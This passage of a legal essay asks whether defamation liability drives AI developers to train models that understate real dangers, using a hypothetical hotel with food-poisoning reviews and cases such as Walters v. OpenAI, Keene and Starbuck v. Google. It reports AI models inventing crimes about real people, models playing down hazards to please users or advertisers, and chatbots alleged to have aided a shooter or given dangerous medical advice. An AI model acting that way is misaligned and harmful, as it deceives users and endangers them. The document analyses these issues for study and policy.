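# Defamation liability and whether it trains AI models to understate real dangers

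## The question, and the legal and technical terms it needs

Defamation is the legal wrong of communicating to others a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. Common-law courts have heard such claims since the late sixteenth century. Since 2023, plaintiffs have also brought them against developers of AI language models, which sometimes invent crimes and attribute them to real people. Some legal scholars worry that liability gives developers a reason to build models that play down bad news, because a developer pays when its model wrongly accuses someone but pays nothing when the model leaves out a real danger. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) warned that liability could encourage "systems that only say positive things about people", or systems that don't discuss people at all.

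It is unsettled whether defamation liability trains AI models to understate real dangers, and two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that models show positivity bias, a systematic tendency to describe things more favourably than the evidence does. The second is that fear of defamation suits causes this bias. A model can soften bad news for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, so evidence of the bias alone does not establish its cause.

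### A hotel with bad reviews

In a hypothetical case, a traveller asks an AI assistant whether a particular hotel is safe. The assistant searches the web and finds several hundred guest reviews, dozens of which report food poisoning, but no inspection report.

Suppose first that the kitchen is clean, and that the complaints came from a coach party who all had the same stomach virus. If the assistant tells the traveller that the hotel's food makes guests ill, it has made a false accusation, which is a damaging and untrue statement of fact about a named party (an identifiable person, company or product). The hotel loses this booking, and perhaps those of everyone else who asks the same question. Its owner has money at stake and an obvious company to sue.

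Now suppose the kitchen really is contaminated, and the assistant writes a pleasant summary of the pool and the breakfast terrace. This is a missed hazard, the error of omitting or playing down a danger that is real and supported by available evidence. The traveller may spend a week in bed, and she will probably blame the hotel, since the summary doesn't show her what it left out. Other guests suffer the same way, but the harm to each is modest and they have little reason to connect it to a chatbot.

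Nobody can be sure from the reviews alone which of these worlds is the real one. The developer therefore has to choose a reporting threshold, which is how probable a hazard must be, on the evidence, before the assistant mentions it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false accusations but more missed hazards. If the threshold were so low that the assistant flagged every hotel with one queasy guest, users would soon ignore its flags. Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a set of law-school materials, makes a similar point about product warnings, which cost almost nothing to add but desensitise or confuse people as they pile up.

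### What counts as defamation, and what does not

The usual American list of the elements of defamation comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that courts often follow. According to EFF's *Defamation*, the plaintiff must show a false and defamatory statement about them, an unprivileged publication to a third party, and fault of at least negligence. The statement must also either be of a kind the law treats as harmful in itself or have caused a specific loss.

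Henderson and colleagues explain that "publication" in defamation law covers any communication to a person other than the plaintiff. A hotel owner who asks the assistant about his own hotel has no claim over what he reads, but an answer to one traveller counts as publication. It is not always a defence that somebody else made the accusation first. Binns and Edwards (2024) point out in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that in English law a person who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author.

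Defamation can harm the reputation of a business as well as a person, and the American Law Institute's *Torts Defamation and Privacy* has a separate section on the defamation of legal entities. Since 2013, England has required "serious harm", and a claimant fails this test if nobody believed the statement. Binns and Edwards doubt that developers' disclaimers about mistakes would help them under this test, partly because customers pay for these products, which suggests that they place some faith in the output.

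To prove fault in the United States, a private person must show negligence, while a public figure must show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. English law imposes liability without proof of intention. A model has no state of mind to examine, so an American court has to look at what the company knew. It remains uncertain whether a general awareness that the model makes things up is enough to prove fault.

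A defamation claim depends on a false statement. The Digital Media Law Project, a legal guide for online publishers, says true statements do not create liability, however much they hurt. The US Supreme Court also protects some false statements so that people aren't deterred from making true ones. Its 1990 opinion in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, reproduced by Justia, explains why. Making critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual assertion "would deter protected speech", because careful speakers would drop true claims they feared they could not prove. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. To limit it, the Court requires plaintiffs who sue the media over matters of public concern to prove falsity, and it accepted that some false accusations would go unpunished because plaintiffs could not prove them false. On purely private matters, many states still make the defendant prove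 truth, according to the Digital Media Law Project.

Opinion is protected on similar grounds, but more narrowly than many people suppose. *Milkovich* concerned a newspaper column implying that a school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Court declined to exempt opinion as a separate category, and observed that putting "in my opinion" in front of "Jones is a liar" changes nothing. It does protect a statement that nobody could prove false, or one that no reasonable reader would take as literal fact.

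A court applied that distinction in a real hotel dispute. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Claims Against TripAdvisor* (2013) describes how the owner of a Tennessee hotel sued the travel site TripAdvisor for placing it on a list of the "Dirtiest Hotels" of 2011. The court ruled against him because it treated "dirtiest" as hyperbole and thought readers understood such rankings as opinion. It added that TripAdvisor could not be liable for its users' reviews either, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what other people post on them.

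An assistant answering the traveller has weaker legal protection because it replies in a sober tone to a factual question, and an inspector could check a claim like "the kitchen gives guests food poisoning". If the assistant only quotes the reviews, section 230 probably protects the developer. If it writes a new sentence about them, Henderson and colleagues think that protection becomes doubtful, because the model has created its own content. Still, an accurate account of what the guests reported, with the reviews attached and no verdict on the kitchen, carries far less risk than a flat accusation, at least in the United States. So American law leaves room for a useful warning. If models withhold one, it is more likely because developers found it easier to avoid the whole subject than to train for careful wording.

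A missed hazard falls under different rules. The nearest claim is failure to warn. Winston & Strawn's *What Is Failure to Warn?* explains that the plaintiff in such a claim alleges that a product lacked an adequate warning about the risks of using it, and that a warning would have prevented the harm. The doctrine developed around manufacturers and the dangers of their own products, but in the traveller's case the danger is in someone else's kitchen.

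### How a developer changes what a model outputs

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of writing, much of it from the internet. A model at that stage rarely declines a question. If a user asks what a certain professor was accused of, the most plausible continuation is an accusation, whether or not one exists. For example, an early version of ChatGPT output the false claim that a court had found Lemley, who has written about trade secrets, liable for misappropriating them.

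Post-training is the stage at which developers reshape a model's behaviour with examples, ratings and written rules. Contractors write good answers for the model to imitate. Raters score its outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those that scored well. In a variant that needs less human labour, the developer supplies a written policy, has the model criticise and rewrite its own answers to fit that policy, and then trains it on the rewrites. The training target is the behaviour that these methods reward. If raters mark down any answer that a hotel owner might resent, the model will learn not to criticise hotels, even when their kitchens are contaminated.

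Some developers publish the rules they train towards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target for training and evaluation, usually up to three months ahead of how its models actually behave. The specification contains hard rules, which users cannot override, and defaults, such as truthfulness, which they can change by explicit instruction.

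Developers can also leave the model alone and alter what surrounds it:

- A system prompt is a hidden instruction that the developer adds to every conversation. Binns and Edwards give the example of telling the model to avoid anything that might be defamatory.
- Retrieval supplies the model with documents, such as the hotel's reviews, and has it answer from them. This reduces invention but does not end it, since the model can still misstate what it retrieved.
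- An output filter checks the finished text and blocks some of it. A filter that matches names is quick to install and crude: it misses people whom the text describes in other words, and it blocks true and harmless statements along with false ones.

These tools differ in how much true information they suppress. Better retrieval can reduce both false accusations and missed hazards, while a name filter removes false accusations and true warnings alike. Henderson and colleagues describe an even more tempting shortcut, tuning the model to be positive instead of accurate. They note that in 2023 software could already classify the tone of a text with over 97% accuracy on a popular benchmark, while a technique that doubled one model's score on a truthfulness test raised it only to 65%. The two tests measure different things and models have improved a great deal since, but in the hotel case tone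 is still easier to judge than truth. Anyone can tell that "guests fell ill" is negative, but finding out whether it is true may require laboratory tests.

### From lawsuits to softened warnings

The hypothesis that liability makes models understate danger is a chain of four links, and it needs all of them:

1. False accusations cost developers more than missed hazards do.
2. Developers notice the difference.
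3. They change training or filters in response.
4. The change suppresses true warnings as well as false ones.

Testing the claim about costs would mean adding up judgments, settlements, legal fees and insurance premiums for each kind of error. There are already reasons to doubt it. Henderson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that companies were unlikely to be liable for most of the falsehoods their models generate, because plaintiffs would struggle to prove fault. The lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson reported in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) that most of the AI defamation suits had ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement. Even winning a lawsuit is expensive, however. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes AI litigation shifting towards product claims, including claims over inadequate warnings. If those succeed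 often enough, missed hazards could become the more expensive error, and the first step of the argument would be false.

Evidence that developers notice the risk of defamation liability would come from internal memos, testimony or their lawyers' advice. Funk and Anderson tell companies to audit outputs that profile individuals or answer questions about organisations, and warn that courts may treat inaction after a complaint as reckless disregard. OpenAI lists its legal staff among the people who give input on the Model Spec, and one of the document's three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate". Legal concerns can therefore affect model behaviour, but neither source shows that concern about defamation has done so.

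The best evidence that liability led developers to change a model would be their own record of the decision. Without that record, researchers can compare the model's outputs before and after a complaint, but developers update their models so often that the timing of a change proves little. Liability might even discourage cautious developers from correcting a model because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, corrective training could help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the problem.

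Testing whether a change to a model suppresses true warnings requires cases with known answers. A tester could collect hotels with confirmed outbreaks and hotels with fabricated complaints, match the two sets for the number and tone of their reviews, and run both through the model before and after the change. If accusations against the clean hotels fall while warnings about the contaminated ones hold steady, the change has made the model more accurate, and the hypothesis that true warnings disappear is wrong about that change. A drop in both would support the hypothesis. The total number of accusations can't distinguish between these outcomes because it falls in both.

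### Other causes of the same behaviour

Suppose the assistant does play down the food poisoning. Several things besides liability could explain it.

A model may understate a danger to please the user. A traveller who has already paid for a hotel room would like to hear that it is fine, and if raters prefer agreeable answers, post-training will reward reassurance. Commercial ties may also be a cause, since a company that earns money from bookings or advertising has a reason to keep hotels happy. OpenAI's Model Spec commits it to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but this is a statement of intent and does not bind its competitors.

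Summarizing can also drop a hazard by accident, without any pressure from a business or its lawyers. A model may leave out thirty reports of illness among four hundred positive hotel reviews when it compresses them into three sentences about the typical stay. Direct quotation can also mislead. Henderson and colleagues found that Google Search had answered a question about what to do during a seizure by extracting a medical site's list of things not to do.

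When a model filters individuals' names, the legal cause may be data protection law rather than defamation law. European data protection rules give living people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected or erased, and Binns and Edwards discuss name filters mainly as a response to those rules. A hotel company has no such right, so a filter that protects only people may have nothing to do with defamation.

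Asking about a hazard that nobody owns helps to separate some of these explanations. Suppose the traveller asks about a public beach where dozens of swimmers report a dangerous current. Nobody will sue over the beach's reputation. If the assistant describes the current plainly but understates the problem with the kitchen, liability remains a possible explanation, as do commercial ties. If it understates both equally, a habit of pleasing users or a weakness in summarising is the simpler explanation, although a model trained to go easy on hotels might do the same with beaches.

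## Liability when a model falsely accuses a named party

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), the summary named Mark Walters, a radio host, as the defendant and said he was accused of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. The real complaint contained no such allegation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and *Walters v. OpenAI* became one of the first American cases about an AI model's false accusation to reach a judgment.

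OpenAI won on summary judgment in May 2025, which means the judge found nothing for a jury to decide. According to Inforrm, a media law blog, the court gave three reasons, any one of which would have defeated the claim.

The court concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, which Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) lists as the first finding. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced pure fiction, he had seen several warnings about inaccurate output, and ChatGPT had responded that it could not provide what he wanted. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he also admitted he had not believed the accusation.

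Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up. But the court looked for evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false, and Walters had none. He could not prove negligence either. Gibson Dunn, the firm that defended OpenAI, attributes this to the company's industry-leading efforts to reduce made-up output and its warnings to users. If the winning side's account is right, a developer that took less care might not have the same defence. Finally, Walters could not show damage, since the only known reader had dismissed the accusation.

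Few plaintiffs would have weaker facts than this one. The false accusations against the people and companies who sued later reached more readers, and several of those plaintiffs had complained to the developer before suing.

### When readers have reason to believe the output

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. In May 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above search results, included the claim that Keene was serving life without parole for murdering three women. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. Keene's relatives and friends saw some of the overviews.

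Google asked a federal court in Illinois to dismiss Keene's claim, citing *Walters*. Judge Thomas Durkin refused on 14 September 2026, in an opinion excerpted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). He reasoned that a person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine wants facts and has none of the hints of unreliability that Riehl had. Google pointed to a disclaimer that overviews "may include mistakes", but Keene's lawyers said their own test searches showed none, and the judge left that dispute for later. He also rejected the argument that readers could have checked Wikipedia, because he thought a citation makes people more confident in the summary and gives them less reason to check it.

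A German court went further and ruled on liability itself. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview answered "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. It also tied the publisher to unrelated companies. It cited a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher. On 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted the publisher and its subsidiary a preliminary injunction against most of these statements.

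Under German precedent, a search engine operator is responsible for what other people's pages say only after it learns of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It held that the statements were Google's own because Google's system had combined several sources into new statements, some of which appeared in none of the sources. Google argued that informed users know to verify AI text. The judges compared an overview to a headline that many people read without the article, and added that the feature would lose most of its value if users had to check every link. Google had not corrected the errors after the publishers sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International, and a similar overview appeared eight days later.

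In December 2025, a First Nation in Canada cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender. The First Nation later apologised. Unlike Walters, MacIsaac's suit against Google in Ontario involves a reader who believed the output and acted on it.

This suggests that disclaimers protect a developer best when its product is visibly unreliable. Inforrm expects that as AI systems improve, users will treat the answers as authoritative despite any disclaimers. A better model should make fewer false accusations, but readers will have more reason to believe the ones that remain. The hotel assistant in the earlier example searches the web and summarises what it finds, with links, so a court would probably consider it closer to an AI Overview than to Riehl's chat session.

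### Fault, and what a complaint changes

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its models. The outputs included invented rape accusations, an invented criminal record and the claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that he told Google about earlier falsehoods through public posts in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs came after those letters.

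Both sides in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* accept, for now, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. Walters could not name anyone at OpenAI who knew about the false output. A complaint can give a company that knowledge. Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. He thought it possible that the letters identified the same false statements, that they reached the people responsible for the outputs, and that those people did nothing.

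On a motion to dismiss, Delaware courts accept a plaintiff's allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Judge Adams even let Starbuck rely on output from one of Google's own models. That output stated that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him, and that the model was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck could not claim the model routinely produced falsehoods and then rely on its output as evidence. The judge conceded that the theory was "sensational", and *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) uses the same word for it. The theory is unlikely to survive expert evidence, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other users' conversations or to its developer's motives.

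Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google acted with actual malice. It is not yet clear who those people are when a large team builds the model. Google said that letters to its lawyers proved nothing about its engineers, but Judge Adams would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing outputs.

Keene makes a similar argument in the amended complaint he filed on 14 October, according to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI litigation. He alleges that he complained to Google three times in 2025 and received a private apology, yet false overviews, including one that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", kept appearing until late September 2026.

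A real criminal record complicates a defamation claim. Judge Durkin did not let Keene proceed over an overview that said he "was convicted of drug trafficking", a statement close to the truth. Keene is now suing over descriptions that he says exaggerate what he did. A developer that wants to avoid such suits could train its model to describe convictions precisely. Training it to omit them would be easier, but would make the model less informative about people who really are dangerous.

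Private plaintiffs generally need to prove only negligence, so the Wolf River Electric case may turn out to be more important. A Google AI Overview falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the solar company. The company sued Google in 2025 and put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court on 9 January 2026 because Google had acted too late. A Taiwanese survey of such disputes, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), found no ruling on the merits by 15 November and no report of an appeal in *Walters*.

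If the Minnesota court treats Wolf River as a private party, it will have to decide what reasonable care means for a system that writes millions of summaries. One obvious precaution is to compare each damaging claim with the page it cites before showing it. This would have caught the false statements about Keene without removing accurate warnings. A negligence standard based on such checks would give developers a reason to make their models more accurate, whereas a rule that held them liable for every damaging error, regardless of care, would give them more reason to make their models say nothing.

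Section 230, the American immunity for content that other people provide, has had little influence on these cases. In *Starbuck*, Google argued about damages, publication and actual malice, but it did not ask the judge to dismiss the case under section 230. It assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The court in *Walters* also decided on other grounds. Companies rarely leave out a defence that they expect to win with, so Google's lawyers may doubt that the immunity covers text its model composes, a question no appeal court has settled.

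### English and German law, and the right to accurate data

A developer's exposure varies a great deal by country.

| | United States | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the claimant prove fault? | Yes: negligence, or actual malice for public figures | Generally no | Not for an injunction |
| Who must prove whether the statement is true? | Usually the claimant, on matters of public concern | The defendant | The defendant, if the statement is seriously damaging |
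| What if the reader didn't believe it? | This helped OpenAI in Georgia, but Delaware does not require belief | Serious harm becomes hard to prove | The court asks how a reasonable reader would understand the statement |
| May companies sue? | Yes | Yes, if they show serious financial loss | Yes |

According to Inforrm, Walters would have struggled in England too, because one sceptical reader is poor evidence of serious harm. English law is also unsettled on whether the developer is the publisher of a model's output. A claimant who overcame both obstacles would be in a stronger position than an American one, because English courts presume a defamatory statement is false and leave the defendant to prove it is true.

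The Munich judgment shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Google defended some of the statements by producing reviews from customers who complained about poor service and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The judges replied that anonymous reviews do not prove what they allege, and that Google had not shown that it or its model had checked them. The court therefore treated the statements as untrue, although nobody had proved them false. The publisher lost on a milder statement, that it worked with a certain debt-collection agency, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden to Google and the publisher had not disproved it.

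Under this approach, a developer needs better evidence for a serious accusation than for a trivial one. This sensibly protects innocent businesses, but it also makes the dangers users most need to hear about, such as fraud or contaminated food, the riskiest for a model to mention before an authority has confirmed them.

European data protection law gives individuals another route. In 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had falsely said that he had murdered two of his own children, alongside true details about his life. Such a complaint goes to a regulator, which can impose a fine, and the person does not have to prove that anyone believed the falsehood. Companies can't use this route, as the Munich court confirmed when it declined to apply data protection law to the publishers.

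### What a model can safely report

None of the three legal systems requires a developer to hide damaging facts it can prove. The Munich judges repeated the German rule that businesses must generally tolerate true statements, even harmful ones. American courts disregard small inaccuracies if the substance of a statement is true.

Most American states protect fair and accurate reports of official proceedings and records, even if the allegations in them later prove false, and English law has similar privileges. An assistant that accurately reports a health inspector's finding against a hotel, or a lawsuit by former guests, therefore has a strong defense. The fair report privilege could not have helped much in *Walters* or in Wolf River's case, because the models described accusations that the official records did not contain. To avoid similar errors, a developer would have to improve how its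 model reads legal documents, but would not need to stop it from mentioning lawsuits.

Opinions are safest when they rest on true facts that the reader can see, as in "Given these inspection results, I would stay elsewhere." The Munich court treated the phrase "dubious business practices" as an opinion but banned it anyway, because it rested on a nonexistent connection to other companies. The court also gave Google's interest in free expression less weight, reasoning that an algorithm's output does not express anyone's convictions. In English law, the defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and it is unclear who at a developer could hold an opinion that its model has only just generated.

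The hardest case is the sentence "guests have reported illness", which is literally true if the reviews exist. Under the repetition rule, courts treat repeating an accusation much like making it, so they look past the words "guests have reported" to what the sentence implies about the kitchen. The fair report privilege does not apply because guest reviews aren't official records. A few American courts also recognise a privilege for neutral reports of newsworthy accusations, but it is too narrow and uncertain for a developer to depend on.

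Careful wording still reduces what the developer would have to prove. English judges distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. "The kitchen makes guests ill" is a statement of the first kind. "Thirty reviewers mention food poisoning, and I found no inspection report" is much closer to the third. The developer would still have to prove something about the hotel, because allegations alone, however many, do not justify suspicion in English law. There is a defence for publication in the public interest, but it depends on the publisher's reasonable belief, and nobody at the developer reads the sentence before the traveller does.

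The same sentence is fairly safe in the United States. Food poisoning at a hotel is plausibly a matter of public concern, so the owner would probably have to prove that his food had not made people ill. He would also have to show that it was careless to report what dozens of people had independently written. If the assistant quoted the reviews directly, the developer could also raise a section 230 defence.

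Germany is the most doubtful of the three. The Munich court banned Google from stating that the publisher ignored written inquiries and failed to unlock paid content, and held that possible support in customer reviews did not excuse these claims. But the overview had presented them as facts in Google's own words, and the court did not rule on a summary that quoted and attributed each complaint. It also refused to ban the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions unethically, because the overview neither contained those words nor forced readers to that conclusion. An assistant that quotes the hotel's reviews, says how many there are and gives no verdict would have a respectable but untested argument.

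### Liability after notice

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who excerpted the Keene opinion for Reason, proposed in 2023 that notice should be central to these cases. If someone tells a developer exactly what false statement its model is making about them, and the developer fails to take reasonable steps to block it, Volokh would treat the developer as knowing that the statement is false, which satisfies the actual malice standard. He was especially concerned with invented quotations and sources, which a developer can check without investigating what the person actually did. He would also allow some negligence claims by private people who can prove a loss.

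The main objection to notice systems is that they lead companies to remove too much. A federal appeals court made this argument in 1997 in *Zeran v. America Online*, a case about an online message board. If a company can be liable for leaving a statement up but not for taking it down, it has an incentive to remove whatever people complain about, whether or not it is true. A hotel with a contaminated kitchen could send an AI developer a letter denying every report of illness. The developer can't inspect the kitchen, and it would not face liability for making its assistant say nothing about the food.

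One reply is that an AI developer is better placed to check a complaint than a message board operator is. The Munich court made this point when it refused to limit Google's duties to obvious violations. Google could compare the overview with the pages it summarised without contacting their authors. This is a good answer where a model has misread or invented a source, as in *Walters*, *Keene* and Wolf River's case. It doesn't solve the hotel problem, where the assistant has reported the reviews accurately and the dispute is about whether the reviewers are right.

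A narrower rule could separate these situations by requiring the developer, after a complaint, to correct any damaging statement that its sources did not support. The developer could keep an accurate, attributed account of what the sources said, and the hotel could still complain to the reviewers or the site that hosts the reviews. This rule would hurt innocent businesses, because fabricated reviews would stay in the assistant's answers until somebody removed them at the source.

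Even when a complaint is well founded, a developer may find it hard to remove only the false accusation. Unlike a website, which can delete one sentence, a model can produce the same accusation in many different words. In Munich, Google argued that the injunction was unnecessary because the offending overviews no longer appeared. The judges disagreed because nothing guaranteed that the system would not generate the statements again. Each violation of their order could cost up to €250,000. Facing that risk, a developer may prefer to suppress all criticism of the company concerned. But it has alternatives, such as the warning in later overviews for similar searches not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

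### What the lawsuits have cost so far

None of these cases has yet produced an award of damages against a developer. OpenAI won in Georgia. In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted criminal, gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error, but he never sued. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum. The Munich court ordered Google to stop making certain statements and to pay 80% of the court costs, but the publishers had not asked for damages in that case.

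The amounts plaintiffs demand are a poor guide to what they might receive. On the first page of his new complaint, Keene seeks at least $2.5 million, but he later asks for "$250.000.000", which is a hundred times as much if the full stops are meant to be commas. Wolf River at least ties its $24.7 million figure to one year's business losses, but no court has tested it.

Legal fees are probably the largest expense so far, although the companies do not publish them. OpenAI hired an expert witness and spent almost two years defending *Walters*, which concerned an accusation that one person read and did not believe. Google now faces discovery in Delaware, where Starbuck's lawyers can seek internal messages about who received his complaints and what they did about them. A company of Google's size can easily absorb such costs, but a small developer might stop answering questions about people and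 businesses if one lawsuit costs more than those answers earn.

As of late 2026, the direct cost of false accusations looks modest for the largest developers, with some chance of a much larger one. That chance has grown this year because courts in Delaware and Illinois let claims proceed and a German court held Google responsible for its model's statements. A large American verdict would most likely go to a private business that can document lost customers and complaints that the developer ignored.

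## Liability when a model fails to warn of a real danger

A traveller who falls ill at a hotel because an AI assistant left out a real outbreak has no ready-made claim against the developer. Her lawyer would probably call it a failure to warn, but people use that phrase for three different duties:

- A manufacturer must warn users about the risks of its own product. A chatbot developer might have to warn that long conversations can make a delusion worse.
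- Some professionals must protect other people from a dangerous client. A developer with a similar duty might have to alert the police when a user describes plans for a shooting.
- A speaker might have to tell a listener about a danger that somebody else poses, such as a hotel's contaminated kitchen.

Only a duty to report dangers caused by others, such as a hotel's contaminated kitchen, is the counterpart of defamation liability. A developer can warn its users about delusions, or report a would-be gunman, without its model saying anything about a hotel. Lawsuits over failures to do those things may be very expensive, but they give the developer no direct reason to lower the threshold at which its model reports a contaminated kitchen.

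### What people are suing over

In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University. The widow of a man killed in the shooting alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. A Pennsylvania woman injured in the attack has filed her own federal suit, as DeBois reports in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (2026). Both plaintiffs say ChatGPT contributed to the crime. In one of its defenses, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

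American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Whether a chatbot developer resembles a therapist depends partly on what the developer knows. A therapist hears the threat, but a chatbot can process one without any employee reading it. Similarly, it helped OpenAI in *Walters* that nobody at the company knew about the false accusation.

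OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment. The widow replied that free speech cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If OpenAI wins on this point, people injured by a chatbot's output will have to fit their claims into an existing exception to free-speech protection. Defamation is one of those exceptions, so a victory for OpenAI could leave AI companies at greater legal risk for false accusations than for failures to warn.

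Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says this led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. If he is right, the model missed a serious danger to his health. Telling him to go to hospital would not have accused anyone of anything, so OpenAI could correct this kind of error without increasing its risk of a defamation suit.

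State attorneys general have mostly challenged how OpenAI describes its product. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law in June 2026, and a federal judge later sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections". Consumer protection statutes generally let a state sue over misleading marketing without proving that it caused a particular person's injury, so these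 cases avoid one of the hardest problems private plaintiffs face.

None of these plaintiffs complains that a model failed to warn of a danger at a named business. That may be because such failures are rare, but it could also be because victims do not notice them or their lawyers think the claims are too weak to bring.

### Why publishers rarely owe readers a warning

In 1988 two mushroom hunters used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, alleging that the book gave misleading information about identifying the deadliest species. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

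Manufacturers of defective products can face strict liability, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The court refused to apply this rule to the ideas in a book because it feared that authors would stop writing about anything that might lead to an injury. The plaintiffs could not win by proving carelessness either, since the court held that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. They also argued that the publisher should at least have printed a warning, but the court replied that the publisher could only know what to warn about by checking the contents, which it had no duty to do.

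Some of the earlier cases the court cited were closer to the hotel example. The publisher of a reference book on prescription drugs escaped liability for leaving out a warning about a drug, and a magazine publisher escaped liability for an injury from a product it had advertised. In both cases, the danger came from someone else's product.

The judges were less protective of publishers on defamation. They listed libel among the claims that can apply to the ideas in a book, and said in a footnote that a plaintiff alleging libel might have "a stronger argument". A guidebook publisher could therefore face more legal risk for falsely saying that a restaurant serves poisonous food than for telling readers they can safely eat a mushroom that is in fact poisonous.

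European judges reached a similar result on narrower grounds. On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not a characteristic of the printed newspaper itself. This ruled out strict liability under EU law but left the reader free to sue for fault under national law.

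Both publishers had printed something false. Courts are usually even less willing to impose liability for saying nothing, so a reader whose guidebook merely omits a danger would have a weaker case than the mushroom hunters did.

The publisher in *Winter* neither wrote nor edited the book and bought finished copies from a British company, whereas an AI developer builds the system that composes each answer. If a court treats an AI Overview as Google's own statement when it defames a publisher, it may do the same when the statement injures a user. The burden of checking also differs, because an assistant that has just retrieved several hundred hotel reviews already has the evidence of food poisoning and could mention it without investigating.

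The Ninth Circuit also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. In one of those cases, from California, a chart failed to show the highest land near a landing site, and its publisher could face strict liability for the missed hazard even though somebody else owned the land. The Ninth Circuit compared charts to a compass and suggested that software might also count as a product when it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". A tool that checks hotels against inspection records looks like a chart, but the developer of a general assistant that chats about a hotel would rely on *Winter*, because the assistant looks more like a guidebook.

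### Silence and false reassurance

When the traveller asks about the contaminated hotel, the assistant could decline to discuss safety, describe only the pool and breakfast terrace, or tell her the hotel is safe. She might get ill in all three cases, but her legal position would differ in each.

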